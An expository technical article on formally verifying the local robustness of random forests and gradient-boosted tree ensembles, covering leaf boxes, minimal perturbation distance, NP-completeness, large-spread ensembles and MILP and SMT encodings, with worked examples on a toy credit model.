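# Verifying the local robustness of tree ensembles: methods, tools and the meaning of violations around test points

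## What a tree ensemble computes and what local robustness means

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds up or averages the outputs of many decision trees. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are the two main kinds. People use them mostly on tabular data, where each case is a row of numbers, such as an applicant's income and debts or the measurements of a cell sample. The model's output changes in jumps, so a very small change in one number can move a case across a threshold and change the prediction. Verifying local robustness means determining whether any small change to a particular input changes its prediction. A verification tool searches everything within a set distance of the input and either proves that the prediction stays the same or reports a violation.

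Tree ensembles are no longer the only serious choice for tabular data. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, compared boosted trees, neural networks and a foundation model (a large network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables) on 3,030 datasets and found no dominant winner. Trees remain in use partly because they are fast. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket Foundation Models*, found foundation models more accurate on average, but the fastest of them took 151 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, while CatBoost, a boosted-tree library, took 1.2 milliseconds on a single ordinary processor core. They argue that the foundation model is too slow for fraud alerts, credit scoring or patient triage. That looks overstated for triage, but much less so for card payments.

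Many of these uses concern individual people, because records about people usually come as tables (*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, 2025). ECB Banking Supervision noted in November 2025 that no bank reported using generative AI for credit scoring and that banks rely on well-established machine learning instead. An applicant has a fair complaint if a model refuses them but approves someone with almost the same figures. In medicine, a small change in the input may be only measurement error. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, trained boosted trees on a public breast-cancer dataset and found a tiny range of one cell measurement in which the predicted likelihood of malignancy drops sharply and then rises again. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. In intrusion detection, an attacker may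 make the change deliberately. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, describes tree ensembles as the strongest and most widely used option for classifying network traffic from summary features such as packet counts and timings. An attacker has some control over 42 of the 82 features in Zaro's data.

### From threshold tests to a sum

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Each test usually compares one feature of the input with a fixed threshold, for example "is x1 at most 5.4?". The input goes left if the answer is yes and right if it is no, until it reaches a leaf, an end point that holds a number. Some trees test several features at once, but *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) notes that ensembles seldom use them, partly because they take more work to build.

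Every test on the way to a leaf limits one feature from one side. The inputs that reach a given leaf therefore fill a rectangular region with one interval per feature, the leaf box. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, write it as

(l1, r1] × (l2, r2] × … × (ld, rd]

for an input with d features. The root of the tree has the whole input space as its box, and each test cuts one interval in two. If the path to a leaf never tests a feature, that feature's interval runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. The round and square brackets matter. A test of the form "at most 5.4" puts the value 5.4 itself in the left-hand box, so the left-hand interval includes its upper end and the right-hand interval excludes its lower end. Together the leaf boxes of one tree cover the input space without overlapping.

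A random forest grows each tree on its own random resample of the training data and considers only a random subset of features at each split, so that the trees make different mistakes. Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, describe two common ways to combine the trees. Either each tree votes for a class and the forest counts the votes, or each tree gives every class a score between 0 and 1 and the forest averages the scores. Gradient boosting grows the trees one after another and fits each new tree to the remaining error of the earlier ones. The ensemble adds up the trees' leaf values and uses a sigmoid function to turn the sum into a probability (*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, 2024).

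With two classes, the prediction of either kind of ensemble depends on the sign of a sum. In a boosted model, the sigmoid function increases steadily and equals one half at zero, so a positive sum means a probability above one half. In a forest that averages scores, subtracting one half from each tree's score for the first class makes the total positive exactly when the average exceeds one half. With more than two classes, a boosted model has one group of trees per class and predicts the class with the largest sum. Chen and colleagues reduce this to the two-class case by combining the trees of two rival classes and reversing the sign of one group's outputs.

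An input lands in exactly one leaf per tree. The intersection of those leaves' boxes is also a box, and the sum is the same everywhere inside it. The ensemble is therefore a step function that is constant inside each box and can jump at the edges.

A made-up credit model with two features and three trees, each with a single test, is small enough to work through by hand.

| Tree | Test | Value if yes | Value if no |
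|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 at most 5.4 | +2 | −1 |
| B | x2 at most 4.3 | −2 | +1 |
| C | x1 at most 5.8 | −1 | +2 |

A positive sum means "approve" and a negative sum means "refuse". At the input p = (5, 5), tree A gives +2, tree B gives +1 and tree C gives −1, so the sum is +2 and the model's output is "approve".

### The neighbourhood and the nearest different prediction

The neighbourhood of an input x with radius ε is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. Most work on the subject measures distance with the L∞ norm, which is the largest change in any single feature, so all features may change by up to ε at once. With two features, the neighbourhood is a square centred on x. Kantchelian and colleagues also consider three other distances: L0 counts the features that change, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, and L2 is straight-line distance. For example, moving from p to a point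 with x1 just past 5.4 and x2 at 4.3 changes them by about 0.4 and 0.7. The length of this move is 0.7 in L∞, about 0.81 in L2, 1.1 in L1 and 2 in L0. L∞ is not useful when every feature is binary, because any change has size 1.

The meaning of a radius also depends on the scale of the features. Chen and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, whereas Zaro uses a standardised logarithmic scale, on which ε = 0.2 lets an attacker roughly double a typical feature. Their values of ε therefore cannot be compared directly.

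A model f is locally robust at x, for radius ε, if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the neighbourhood. If some x′ gets a different prediction, the neighbourhood contains a violation, and that x′ is a counterexample. For p and ε = 1 the neighbourhood is the square in which both features run from 4 to 6. The thresholds cut it into six cells, and adding up the three trees in each cell gives:

| | x1 from 4 to 5.4 | x1 above 5.4, up to 5.8 | x1 above 5.8, up to 6 |
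|---|---|---|---|
| **x2 above 4.3, up to 6** | 2 + 1 − 1 = +2, approve | −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, refuse | −1 + 1 + 2 = +2, approve |
| **x2 from 4 to 4.3** | 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, refuse | −1 − 2 − 1 = −4, refuse | −1 − 2 + 2 = −1, refuse |

The model predicts refusal in four of the six cells, so it is not locally robust at p for this radius. The input (5.5, 5) is one of infinitely many counterexamples.

The minimal perturbation r* is the distance from an input to the nearest point with a different prediction. For a step function, this is the distance to the nearest box with a different prediction. The L∞ distance to a box is the largest gap along any feature, where the gap is zero if the input lies within the box's interval and otherwise the distance to the interval's nearer end. The refusing cell in the upper row of the table is 0.4 from p, and the three in the lower row are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 away,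 from left to right, so r* = 0.4.

However, no refused input lies at exactly that distance. At x1 = 5.4 tree A still gives +2, since its test includes the threshold, and the model still approves. It refuses at 5.41, 5.401 and 5.4001, so the distance to a refused input can be arbitrarily close to 0.4 but never equal to it. This makes r* an infimum, or greatest lower bound, but not a minimum. The model is therefore locally robust at p for ε = 0.4 but for no larger radius. In the other direction, tree B already gives −2 at x2 = 4.3, so there is a refused input at exactly distance 0.7. Kantchelian and colleagues met the same difficulty in their solver-based method and added a guard value of 0.0001 to move past the open endpoint. A margin that small matters only when ε falls almost exactly on a threshold.

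Ties also need a convention. Ranzato and Zanella let a classifier return every class with the top score and count a new tie as a change. In one of their examples, a forest of 100 trees correctly classifies a handwritten 7 but returns both 2 and 7 for a copy in which each pixel's brightness differs by at most one step. Their tool Silva reports the copy as a counterexample. In the three-tree example, no sum is zero, so there are no ties.

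Local robustness does not require a prediction to be correct, so a model that approves everybody is locally robust everywhere. Verified accuracy therefore counts only the test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that a tool proves locally robust. Chen and colleagues obtained a verified accuracy of 78% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.2 with a boosted model trained for robustness. Ranzato and Zanella use "stability" for an unchanged prediction, right or wrong, and "robustness" for the share of inputs that are both stable and correct, so "robustness" figures from different papers may measure different things.

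Global robustness is a stronger property, which requires that the prediction never change within ε of any input. No model that predicts both classes on a continuous input space can have it for a fixed ε, because the two classes meet somewhere. Chandra and colleagues give the example of university admission by grades, where any cut-off separates two applicants with almost equal grades. A violation therefore does not prove that the model is faulty. For a published boosted-tree model, Chandra and colleagues found 258 violations in the neighbourhoods of 2,200 test points and sorted them by the labels of the nearby training data.

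A good local result covers only inputs close to those tested. Zaro altered known network attacks within ε = 0.2, and a random forest and a boosted model each still detected 99.7% of them under the strongest search tried. But when Zaro left whole attack families out of training, the forest detected on average 76.2% of the missing family's traffic and the boosted model 40.2%.

### Closing in on r* from both sides

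A neighbourhood contains infinitely many points, so nobody can check them one by one. Ranzato and Zanella remark that even if every feature could only be 0 or 1, the number of combinations would grow exponentially with the number of features. For neural networks, the usual shortcut is to follow the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, towards a different prediction. This fails for a tree ensemble because its output is a step function. Around p, the sum of the three trees is +2 at every point with x1 up to 5.4 and x2 above 4.3, so the slope is zero and gives no direction. At the threshold, the sum jumps and has no slope. The same problem affects training. The standard way to harden a neural network is to add gradient-based adversarial examples to its training data. To treat random forests and boosted trees in a similar way, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) had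 to use examples from a random search instead.

An attack is any procedure that looks for a counterexample. The distance to any counterexample it finds is an upper bound on r*. Finding none proves nothing about r*, because a better search might have succeeded. Suppose a search on the three-tree model tries only the two ends of each feature's range, with ε = 1. It moves x1 to 4 and then to 6 and gets "approve" both times, missing the strip between 5.4 and 5.8 where the output is "refuse". It then moves x2 to 4 and gets "refuse". This is a genuine counterexample, but its distance of 1 is two and a half times r*.

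Zaro recognised this weakness in one of the attacks in the study, which tried only the two ends, and added another that tests values just below and just above each threshold in the trees. On the three-tree model, the new attack would immediately find the refusal just past 5.4. It made little difference on the network data, where at ε = 0.2 the forest detected 99.7% of the altered network attacks under the new search and 99.8% under the old one. The choice of attack has mattered much more elsewhere. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) presents an attack that searches over combinations of leaves, changing the leaf of one tree at a time. On a boosted model for MNIST, its counterexamples were on average 2.07 times as far away as the exact optimum. For three earlier attacks that did not use the leaves, the ratios were 4, 8.36 and 13.93.

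A verifier works from the other side. Once it has proved that the prediction is constant within radius ε, r* cannot be smaller than ε, so a proof gives a lower bound. By repeating the yes-or-no question at different radii and halving the interval each time, a tool can home in on the largest radius it is able to prove. Chen and colleagues set all three quantities side by side for ordinary boosted models, averaged over 500 test inputs per dataset:

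| Dataset | Lower bound from the verifier | Exact r* | Upper bound from an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 |
| diabetes | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.047 |
| webspam | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 |

On the breast-cancer data, either bound would have been good enough. On webspam, the attack overestimated the safe distance by a factor of about 35, so judging the model by that attack alone would have been badly misleading. The verifier underestimated the distance by a third, which is an error on the cautious side.

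A verifier is sound if it never declares an input robust when it is not, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case as robust or violated. Ranzato and Zanella's method computes a set of classes that is guaranteed to contain every class the model predicts anywhere in the neighbourhood. If the set contains only the original prediction, the method can soundly conclude that the input is robust. The set may also contain classes that the model never predicts there, in which case the method cannot prove that a robust input is robust. This happens when a shortcut admits combinations of leaves that no input can reach. For example, reaching both the +2 leaf of tree A and the +2 leaf of tree C would require x1 to be at most 5.4 and above 5.8 at once. The method becomes complete when it rules out all such combinations.

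A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle every case only if it has unlimited time. Kantchelian and colleagues proved the general problem NP-complete, so in practice some cases may stay undecided. Zaro ran an exact solver on altered attack traffic under a time limit. Across all runs, it found 55 genuine evasions and left 49 cases undecided, some because time ran out and some because the solver's proposed counterexample did not fool the actual model. Zaro therefore reports a range for the share of attacks that the random forest provably still detects. At ε = 0.5, it is at least 98.8%, counting only finished proofs, and at most 99.3%.

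## How hard the question is, and which ensembles make it easy

For a single tree, one pass over the leaves gives r*, the exact distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. For an ensemble, no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from how leaves of different trees combine, and it largely disappears if the trees' thresholds are far enough apart.

### One tree

In a single tree, every leaf box has one label. To find r*, Chen and colleagues measure the L∞ distance from the input to each box with a different label and take the smallest.

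Suppose a single tree first tests whether x1 is at most 5.4. If so, it refuses applicants with x2 at most 4.3 and approves the rest. If not, it refuses those with x2 at most 7 and approves the rest. The tree approves the input p = (5, 5). One refusing leaf covers inputs with x1 at most 5.4 and x2 at most 4.3, which is 0.7 away from p. The other covers inputs with x1 above 5.4 and x2 at most 7, which is 0.4 away because only x1 has to change. So r* = 0.4.

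Writing out d intervals for each of the tree's n nodes takes O(nd) time. Chen and colleagues also give a faster version that keeps only one box and one running distance in memory. Each step down the tree narrows a single interval, so the distance either stays the same or rises to the new gap on that feature. On the way back up, the algorithm restores the old interval. This takes O(n) time, which is linear in the size of the tree. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) extends the linear-time version to L0, L1, L2 and similar distances by updating only the changed feature's share of the total.

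In principle, the same method works for an ensemble, because one can combine the trees into a single large tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. But 100 trees with 8 leaves each could produce a tree with 8^100 leaves, or about 2 × 10^90, which makes a method that is linear in the number of leaves impractical.

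### Why ensembles are hard

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that deciding whether a tree ensemble has any input for which the sum of its trees' outputs is positive is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Here the proof is the input itself, and checking it means running it through the trees, which takes time proportional to the size of the model. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every other problem in NP.

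Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about trees. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "x0 is true, or x1 is false, or x2 is true". The question is whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. The translation has four steps:

1. Each variable becomes a feature. A value above 0.5 stands for "true" and any other value for "false".
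2. Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables one after another.
3. Exactly one path through the tree makes the clause false. In the example, x0 is false, x1 is true and x2 is false. The leaf at the end of that path gets minus the number of clauses, so −13 if the formula has 13 clauses.
4. Every other leaf gets +1.

If an assignment satisfies all 13 clauses, the sum is +13. If it violates any clause, the sum is at most −13 + 12 = −1. So some input gives the ensemble a positive sum exactly when the formula has a solution. The translation takes linear time, so a fast method for tree ensembles would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

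This argument uses the whole input space, but searching only a small neighbourhood does not make the problem easier. Setting every feature to exactly 0.5 makes every variable false. If that assignment satisfies the formula, there is nothing left to solve. Otherwise the sum at this input is negative. An L∞ neighbourhood of any positive radius around the input extends to both sides of every threshold, so it contains every possible assignment. It therefore contains a violation exactly when the formula has a solution.

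A counterexample is a short proof of a violation, but nobody knows a comparably short proof of robustness that exists in every case. The NP-completeness result rules out a polynomial-time method for all ensembles only if P and NP are different, which nobody has proved. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time, had been refuted with a machine-checked proof. That refutation doesn't change the NP-completeness result, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still far slower than polynomial. Chandra and colleagues proved that finding glitches in tree ensembles is also NP-complete.

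### Combinations of leaves as cliques

NP-completeness alone does not show whether the difficulty comes from the number of trees, leaves or features. Chen and colleagues separated these factors by turning the problem into one about a graph. Each leaf whose box overlaps the neighbourhood becomes a node. A line joins two of these leaves if their boxes overlap, which is possible only for leaves of different trees.

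An input reaches one leaf in each of the K trees, so the boxes of those K leaves must all share a point. The graph records only which pairs of boxes overlap, but this is enough, because boxes that all overlap in pairs also share a common point. This isn't true of every shape. Three discs, for example, can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point. Chen and colleagues prove the result for boxes one feature at a time. On a single feature the boxes are intervals. Every interval overlaps the one that starts furthest to the right and starts no later than it does, so every interval must end beyond that rightmost start. The points just past that start therefore lie in all the intervals. Choosing such a value for each feature gives a point that lies in all the boxes.

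Under L∞ the neighbourhood is also a box, so the same argument guarantees that it overlaps the shared region. The argument fails for L2, where neighbourhoods are round. From p = (5, 5), the region with x1 above 5.4 is 0.4 away and the region with x2 at most 4.3 is 0.7 away. A disc of radius 0.75 around p intersects both regions but misses their overlap, which is about 0.81 away. The argument also fails for trees that test several features in a single split, because their leaf regions are not boxes.

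A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair is joined. Under L∞, the combinations of leaves that some input in the neighbourhood can reach are exactly the cliques with one leaf from each tree. If the model approves the original input, a violation is such a clique whose leaf values add up to a negative number. The three-tree credit model from the previous section has two leaves per tree, which makes eight combinations. With ε = 1 around p, every leaf box overlaps the neighbourhood, and the only leaves of different trees that are not joined are the +2 leaf of tree A (x1 at most 5.4) and the +2 leaf of tree C (x1 above 5.8), which rules out two combinations. The other six are cliques and correspond to the six cells of the table in that section, four of which have negative sums.

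Chen and colleagues list the cliques by adding one tree at a time. They intersect every leaf box of the first tree with every leaf box of the second, discard the empty results, and treat each remaining overlap as a new box. They then intersect those boxes with the leaf boxes of the third tree, and so on. Their faster multi-level bounding algorithm uses the same graph but stops before merging all the trees.

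Counting the cliques gives two limits on the work for K trees with at most n leaves each and d features. Choosing one leaf from each tree allows at most n^K combinations. The other limit comes from the geometry. There are at most Kn leaf boxes, and on any one feature they have at most 2Kn end points between them. Cutting each feature at all its end points divides the input space into roughly (2Kn)^d cells, and the ensemble's sum is constant inside each cell. Every clique contains at least one cell, so there cannot be more cliques than cells. Exact verification therefore takes at most

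min( O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d) )

time. For a fixed small number of features, the second limit is polynomial. With 2 features and 100 trees of 8 leaves, it comes to 1,600², or about 2.6 million cells, in place of the 2 × 10^90 combinations. Doubling the number of trees only quadruples it. With 28 features, doubling the number of trees multiplies the limit by 2^28, or about 268 million. For the hundreds of features in image data, neither limit is of any practical use unless there are very few trees.

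### Keeping thresholds apart

Restricting every tree to a single test also makes the question easy under L∞, although Calzavara and colleagues write that the hardness largely carries over to such ensembles. Each tree then depends on only one feature, and under L∞ each feature moves independently of the others. A verifier can therefore find the worst value of each feature separately and add up the results, without searching through combinations. The three-tree credit model is an ensemble of this kind. As x1 runs from 4 to 6, trees A and C together give +1, then −2, then +1. As x2 runs over the same range, tree B gives −2 or +1. The lowest possible sum is −2 − 2 = −4.

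But one-test trees are too simple for many tasks, so Calzavara and colleagues look for a condition that allows deeper trees but stops them from interfering with each other. They illustrate the interference with a vote among three trees, where x1 = 11 and an attacker can move it up or down by as much as 2. The first two trees have thresholds at 10 and 12. Lowering x1 to 10 or below makes the first tree misclassify, and raising it above 12 makes the second misclassify. Two of the three trees are therefore vulnerable on their own, but no value of x1 makes both fail, so the majority vote never changes. A verifier that checked each tree alone and added up the failures would wrongly report a violation.

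The third tree's threshold is 17, which is 5 away from the second tree's. The attacker's range is only 4 wide, so no input is within reach of both. An ensemble is large-spread for a radius ε if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart. Thresholds within one tree can be arbitrarily close. From any given input, an attacker limited to changes of ε can then cross thresholds on a given feature in at most one tree. Successful attacks on different trees therefore use different features, and the attacker can combine them. The credit model has thresholds on x1 at 5.4 and 5.8, so it is large-spread only for radii below 0.2.

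Verifying a forest that decides by majority vote now takes three steps. The verifier first runs the linear-time algorithm on each tree to find the smallest change to the input (the attack) that makes the tree vote wrongly. If fewer than half the trees are vulnerable within the radius, the input is robust. Otherwise, the verifier takes just enough of the smallest attacks to form a majority and checks whether their combined size fits within the radius. Under L∞, the combined size is the largest of the individual sizes, so it always fits, and counting the vulnerable trees is enough. The total time is O(N + m log m) for m trees with N total nodes, where the m log m term comes from sorting the attacks.

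Ordinary training does not produce such forests. Calzavara and colleagues found that on their datasets any two trees of an ordinary forest violated the condition. They also proved that picking a large-spread subset of a given size from a forest is NP-hard. Their training method therefore adjusts the trees as well as selecting them. It trains up to six times as many trees as it needs, adds them one by one, and pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts until the conflict is gone or it gives up on that tree. This moves part of the difficulty from verification to training, which is better because a training shortcut that goes wrong may lower accuracy or lose a tree but never produces a false proof.

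The loss in accuracy varies a great deal. The table shows forests of 101 trees at the largest radius tried on each dataset. REWEMA is a malware dataset, and both image datasets contain only two classes. Some results are ranges because Silva, Ranzato and Zanella's verifier could not settle every input within one second.

| Dataset | ε | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Verified accuracy, ordinary | Verified accuracy, large-spread |
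|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (2 or 6) | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| REWEMA | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

On MNIST, the restriction makes the model much more robust without reducing its accuracy. On Webspam, it lowers accuracy by nine points and raises verified accuracy by one, which isn't worthwhile unless fast proofs matter for their own sake.

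On the MNIST test set of about 4,200 images, the new verifier settled every case for the large-spread forest in 129 seconds, using 0.03 gigabytes of memory. Silva took 14,448 seconds and 64 gigabytes for the ordinary forest and left 190 images undecided, with a limit of one minute per image. The tools checked different forests, so the 112-fold difference in time reflects the whole approach, including training, and not just the verification algorithm.

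The radius is the main limitation. A developer has to choose it before training, and a forest built for ε = 0.015 may not be large-spread at ε = 0.03. A large radius also limits how many trees can use the same feature. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.2, thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.4 apart, so at most three trees can use that feature.

### Boosted trees and the attacker's budget

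Majority voting gives every tree equal weight, but boosted models do not. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to sums of leaf values. For L∞ the method is even simpler. The verifier finds the reachable leaf in each tree that pushes the sum furthest towards the other class. Because the trees are large-spread, one input can reach all those leaves at once, so the verifier only needs to add up their values and check whether the prediction changes. This takes linear time.

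At the input (5.3, 4.4), the credit model's sum is +2. With ε = 0.15, tree A can fall from +2 to −1 and tree B from +1 to −2, while tree C stays at −1. The worst sum is −4, which occurs at the input (5.45, 4.25).

With L1 or L2, a single limit applies to the changes in all features together, so the attacker has to decide how to divide the allowed change among them. Calzavara and colleagues give the example of a tree in which a change of size 5 raises the output from 0.2 to 0.8, while a change of size 1 raises it only to 0.3. Whether the smaller change is the better choice depends on the other trees. This is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit.

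They prove that this version is NP-hard for L1 by translating the Subset Sum problem into it. Subset Sum asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 6 and the target is 8. Each number gets its own feature and its own one-test tree. The tree for 3 outputs 0 if its feature is at most 3 and outputs 3 otherwise, and the other two trees work the same way. The model predicts the positive class if the sum of the outputs reaches 8, and the attacker may change the features by at most 8 in total. All features start at 0.25, where the sum is 0. Pushing the first two features just past 3 and 5 takes a total change slightly above 2.75 + 4.75 = 7.5 and brings the sum to 8, so there is a violation. If the target and the limit are both 7, that change is too large, and pushing the third feature past 6 brings the sum only to 6. There is then no violation,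 just as no subset adds up to 7. Starting at 0.25 instead of 0 leaves the attacker enough room to step past the thresholds, but shortens the total distance by less than 1.

The argument extends to L2 and other finite norms. Calzavara and colleagues also state the result for L0, but it does not hold up. Their L0 construction turns a number s into a tree with s features, so a 30-digit number would need around 10^30 features, and the translation is no longer polynomial. Their own verification method also contradicts the claim, because it runs in polynomial time under L0. The method fills in a table with a row for each tree and a column for each unit of budget. Each entry is the largest shift in the sum that the attacker can achieve with that budget and the trees processed so far. Under L0 the budget is a number of features, so the table never needs more than d + 1 columns.

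For L1 and L2, the same table works after the distances are scaled to whole numbers. Every extra decimal place can then make the table ten times as wide. The method is therefore pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers but not in their number of digits. A verifier can save time by rounding the distances down and the budget up. It remains sound but may fail to prove that some robust inputs are robust.

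Boosting also reduces the loss of accuracy. The training method stops later trees from using thresholds too close to those in earlier trees, but each new tree can correct errors that this restriction caused in earlier trees. In the published version of *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, large-spread models trained for L∞ matched the accuracy of ordinary boosted models on all three datasets, at 97% on Fashion-MNIST and 99% on MNIST and Webspam. Under L0 and L1, they lost at most three percentage points. They were not always more robust than ordinary models, and at the largest L1 radius on Fashion-MNIST their verified accuracy was 66%, against 72% for the ordinary model.

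For the timings, Calzavara and colleagues compared models with the same numbers of trees and nodes on 500 test inputs. The L∞ results, in seconds, were:

| Dataset | ε | Silva, ordinary model | New verifier, large-spread model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.005 | 172 | 12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 3,448 | 4 |
| MNIST (2 or 6) | 0.01 | 1 | 13 |
| MNIST (2 or 6) | 0.03 | 3 | 3 |
| Webspam | 0.0004 | 216 | 5 |
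| Webspam | 0.0008 | 2,142 | 4 |

On Fashion-MNIST and Webspam, the ordinary models take much longer to verify as the radius grows. On MNIST, Silva was at least as fast as the new verifier, and Calzavara and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for this.

### Worst cases and trained models

NP-completeness means that some ensembles are hard to verify if P and NP differ, but these need not be ensembles that training produces. When Kantchelian and colleagues published the proof, they noted that the models produced by common learning methods might be easy to verify in practice.

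Many ensembles are easy to verify in practice. Chen and colleagues trained a boosted model on diabetes data with 8 features, using 20 trees of at most 32 leaves. The two limits for a model of that size are about 10^30 and 7 × 10^24, yet an exact solver found r* in 0.061 seconds per input on average. For HIGGS, a physics dataset with 28 features, the model had 300 deeper trees and the solver took 68 minutes per input. That is slow, but the smaller of the two limits for this model is around 10^145, so the limits are a very poor guide to actual running times.

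Training for robustness sometimes makes verification harder. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened a boosted model for telling a handwritten 2 from a 6 by adding altered images to the training data in every round. The ordinary model had 1,000 trees of depth 4, and the solver found the exact optimum for all 100 test images. The hardened model had 1,000 trees of depth 6 and was slightly more accurate, but the solver was still running after a day on a six-core machine. Chen and colleagues used a different method of robust training, and the solver's average time rose from 19 to 41 minutes on Fashion-MNIST but fell from 68 to 59 minutes on HIGGS.

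Verification time varies just as much between inputs to the same model. When Calzavara and colleagues ran Silva on the ordinary MNIST forest, it settled about 90% of the images in less than a second each, but another 166 images, or 4%, were still undecided after ten minutes each. The worst-case limit depends only on the numbers of trees, leaves and features, so it is the same for every image and can't be used to predict which will be slow.

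## Exact proofs with general-purpose solvers

Worst-case limits are poor guides to running time, so many researchers give the problem to a general-purpose solver and see how long it takes. The solver is a program that searches for values that meet a list of conditions. Here the conditions describe the ensemble, the neighbourhood and the requirement that the prediction differ from the original one. If the solver finds such values, they give a counterexample. If it proves that there are none, the input is locally robust.

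### Mixed-integer linear programming

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) minimises a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Kantchelian and colleagues turn the search for r* into such a program. Each threshold test gets a variable that is 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false, and identical tests in different trees share one variable. Each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the input reaches it and 0 otherwise.

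In the three-tree credit model, let pA, pB and pC be the test variables. Let yA and nA be the variables for the "yes" and "no" leaves of tree A, and likewise for B and C. The input is again p = (5, 5), which the model approves, and t stands for the L∞ distance. Leaving out the small guard value for open endpoints, the whole program is:

| Purpose | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ordering of the thresholds on x1 | pA ≤ pC |
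| One leaf per tree | yA + nA = 1, yB + nB = 1, yC + nC = 1 |
| Leaves agree with tests | yA = pA, yB = pB, yC = pC |
| The model refuses | 2yA − nA − 2yB + nB − yC + 2nC ≤ 0 |
| Distance moved on x1 | 0.8 − 0.4pA − 0.4pC ≤ t |
| Distance moved on x2 | 0.7pB ≤ t |
| Objective | make t as small as possible |

The ordering condition stops the solver from combining the +2 leaves of trees A and C, because no input reaches both. For example, the model refuses the input (5.6, 3.9) and everything in its neighbourhood for ε = 0.3. Without the condition, the solver could still add up 2 − 2 + 2 = +2 and report a false violation.

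The distance conditions work because x1 affects the prediction only through the interval it falls in. The distance from the test point is 0 for the interval up to 5.4, 0.4 for the interval between 5.4 and 5.8, and 0.8 for the interval above 5.8. The expression 0.8 − 0.4pA − 0.4pC gives exactly these three values. Other distances need only different weights. For L0, the solver minimises (1 − pA) + pB, the number of features that change. L2 also stays linear, because the squared distance to each interval is a constant that can be computed beforehand.

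In deeper trees, the encoding must also handle tests that some inputs never reach. Suppose a tree first tests x1, and only inputs that pass go on to a test of x2 with leaves l1 (yes) and l2 (no). The condition for the second test, with variable q, is l1 ≤ q ≤ 1 − l2. If the input reaches l1, q must be 1, and if it reaches l2, q must be 0. If the input fails the first test, both leaf variables are 0 and the tree places no limit on q.

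MILP solvers usually work by branch and bound. The solver first lets the test variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy. In the credit model the smallest t is then about 0.17, with pA at about 0.58. No input corresponds to such a value, but dropping a requirement can only lower the minimum, so r* must be at least 0.17. The solver then tries pA = 0 and pA = 1 separately:

- With pA = 0, the smallest t is 0.4. All the variables are whole numbers at this point, so it describes a real group of inputs, the strip just past 5.4.
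- With pA = 1, the smallest t is about 0.47, even with fractions allowed. Nothing in this branch can beat 0.4, so the solver drops it.

This proves that r* = 0.4 without checking all six cells of the model. Kantchelian and colleagues speed up the solver by declaring only the test variables as whole numbers, which gives it fewer variables to branch on. The conditions still force the leaf variables to 0 or 1.

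The program can also include constraints that exclude impossible inputs. A common example is a category stored as K binary features, exactly one of which must be 1. If each test variable is 1 when its feature is below 0.5, the K variables must add up to K − 1.

### Logic with arithmetic

SAT solvers decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers also accept statements about numbers, so the translation can stay close to the trees themselves. Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, write each path as "all these tests hold and the tree's output is this value", each tree as a choice between its paths, and the ensemble as all its trees together with an equation for the sum. For the credit model at p with ε = 0.3, the solver gets five conditions:

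- (x1 ≤ 5.4 and a = 2) or (x1 > 5.4 and a = −1)
- (x2 ≤ 4.3 and b = −2) or (x2 > 4.3 and b = 1)
- (x1 ≤ 5.8 and c = −1) or (x1 > 5.8 and c = 2)
- 4.7 ≤ x1 ≤ 5.3 and 4.7 ≤ x2 ≤ 5.3
- a + b + c ≤ 0

No values meet all five, so the model is locally robust at p for this radius. If ε were 1, the values x1 = 5.5 and x2 = 5 would meet them. The formula needs no ordering condition, because the solver's arithmetic already rules out a number that is both at most 5.4 and above 5.8.

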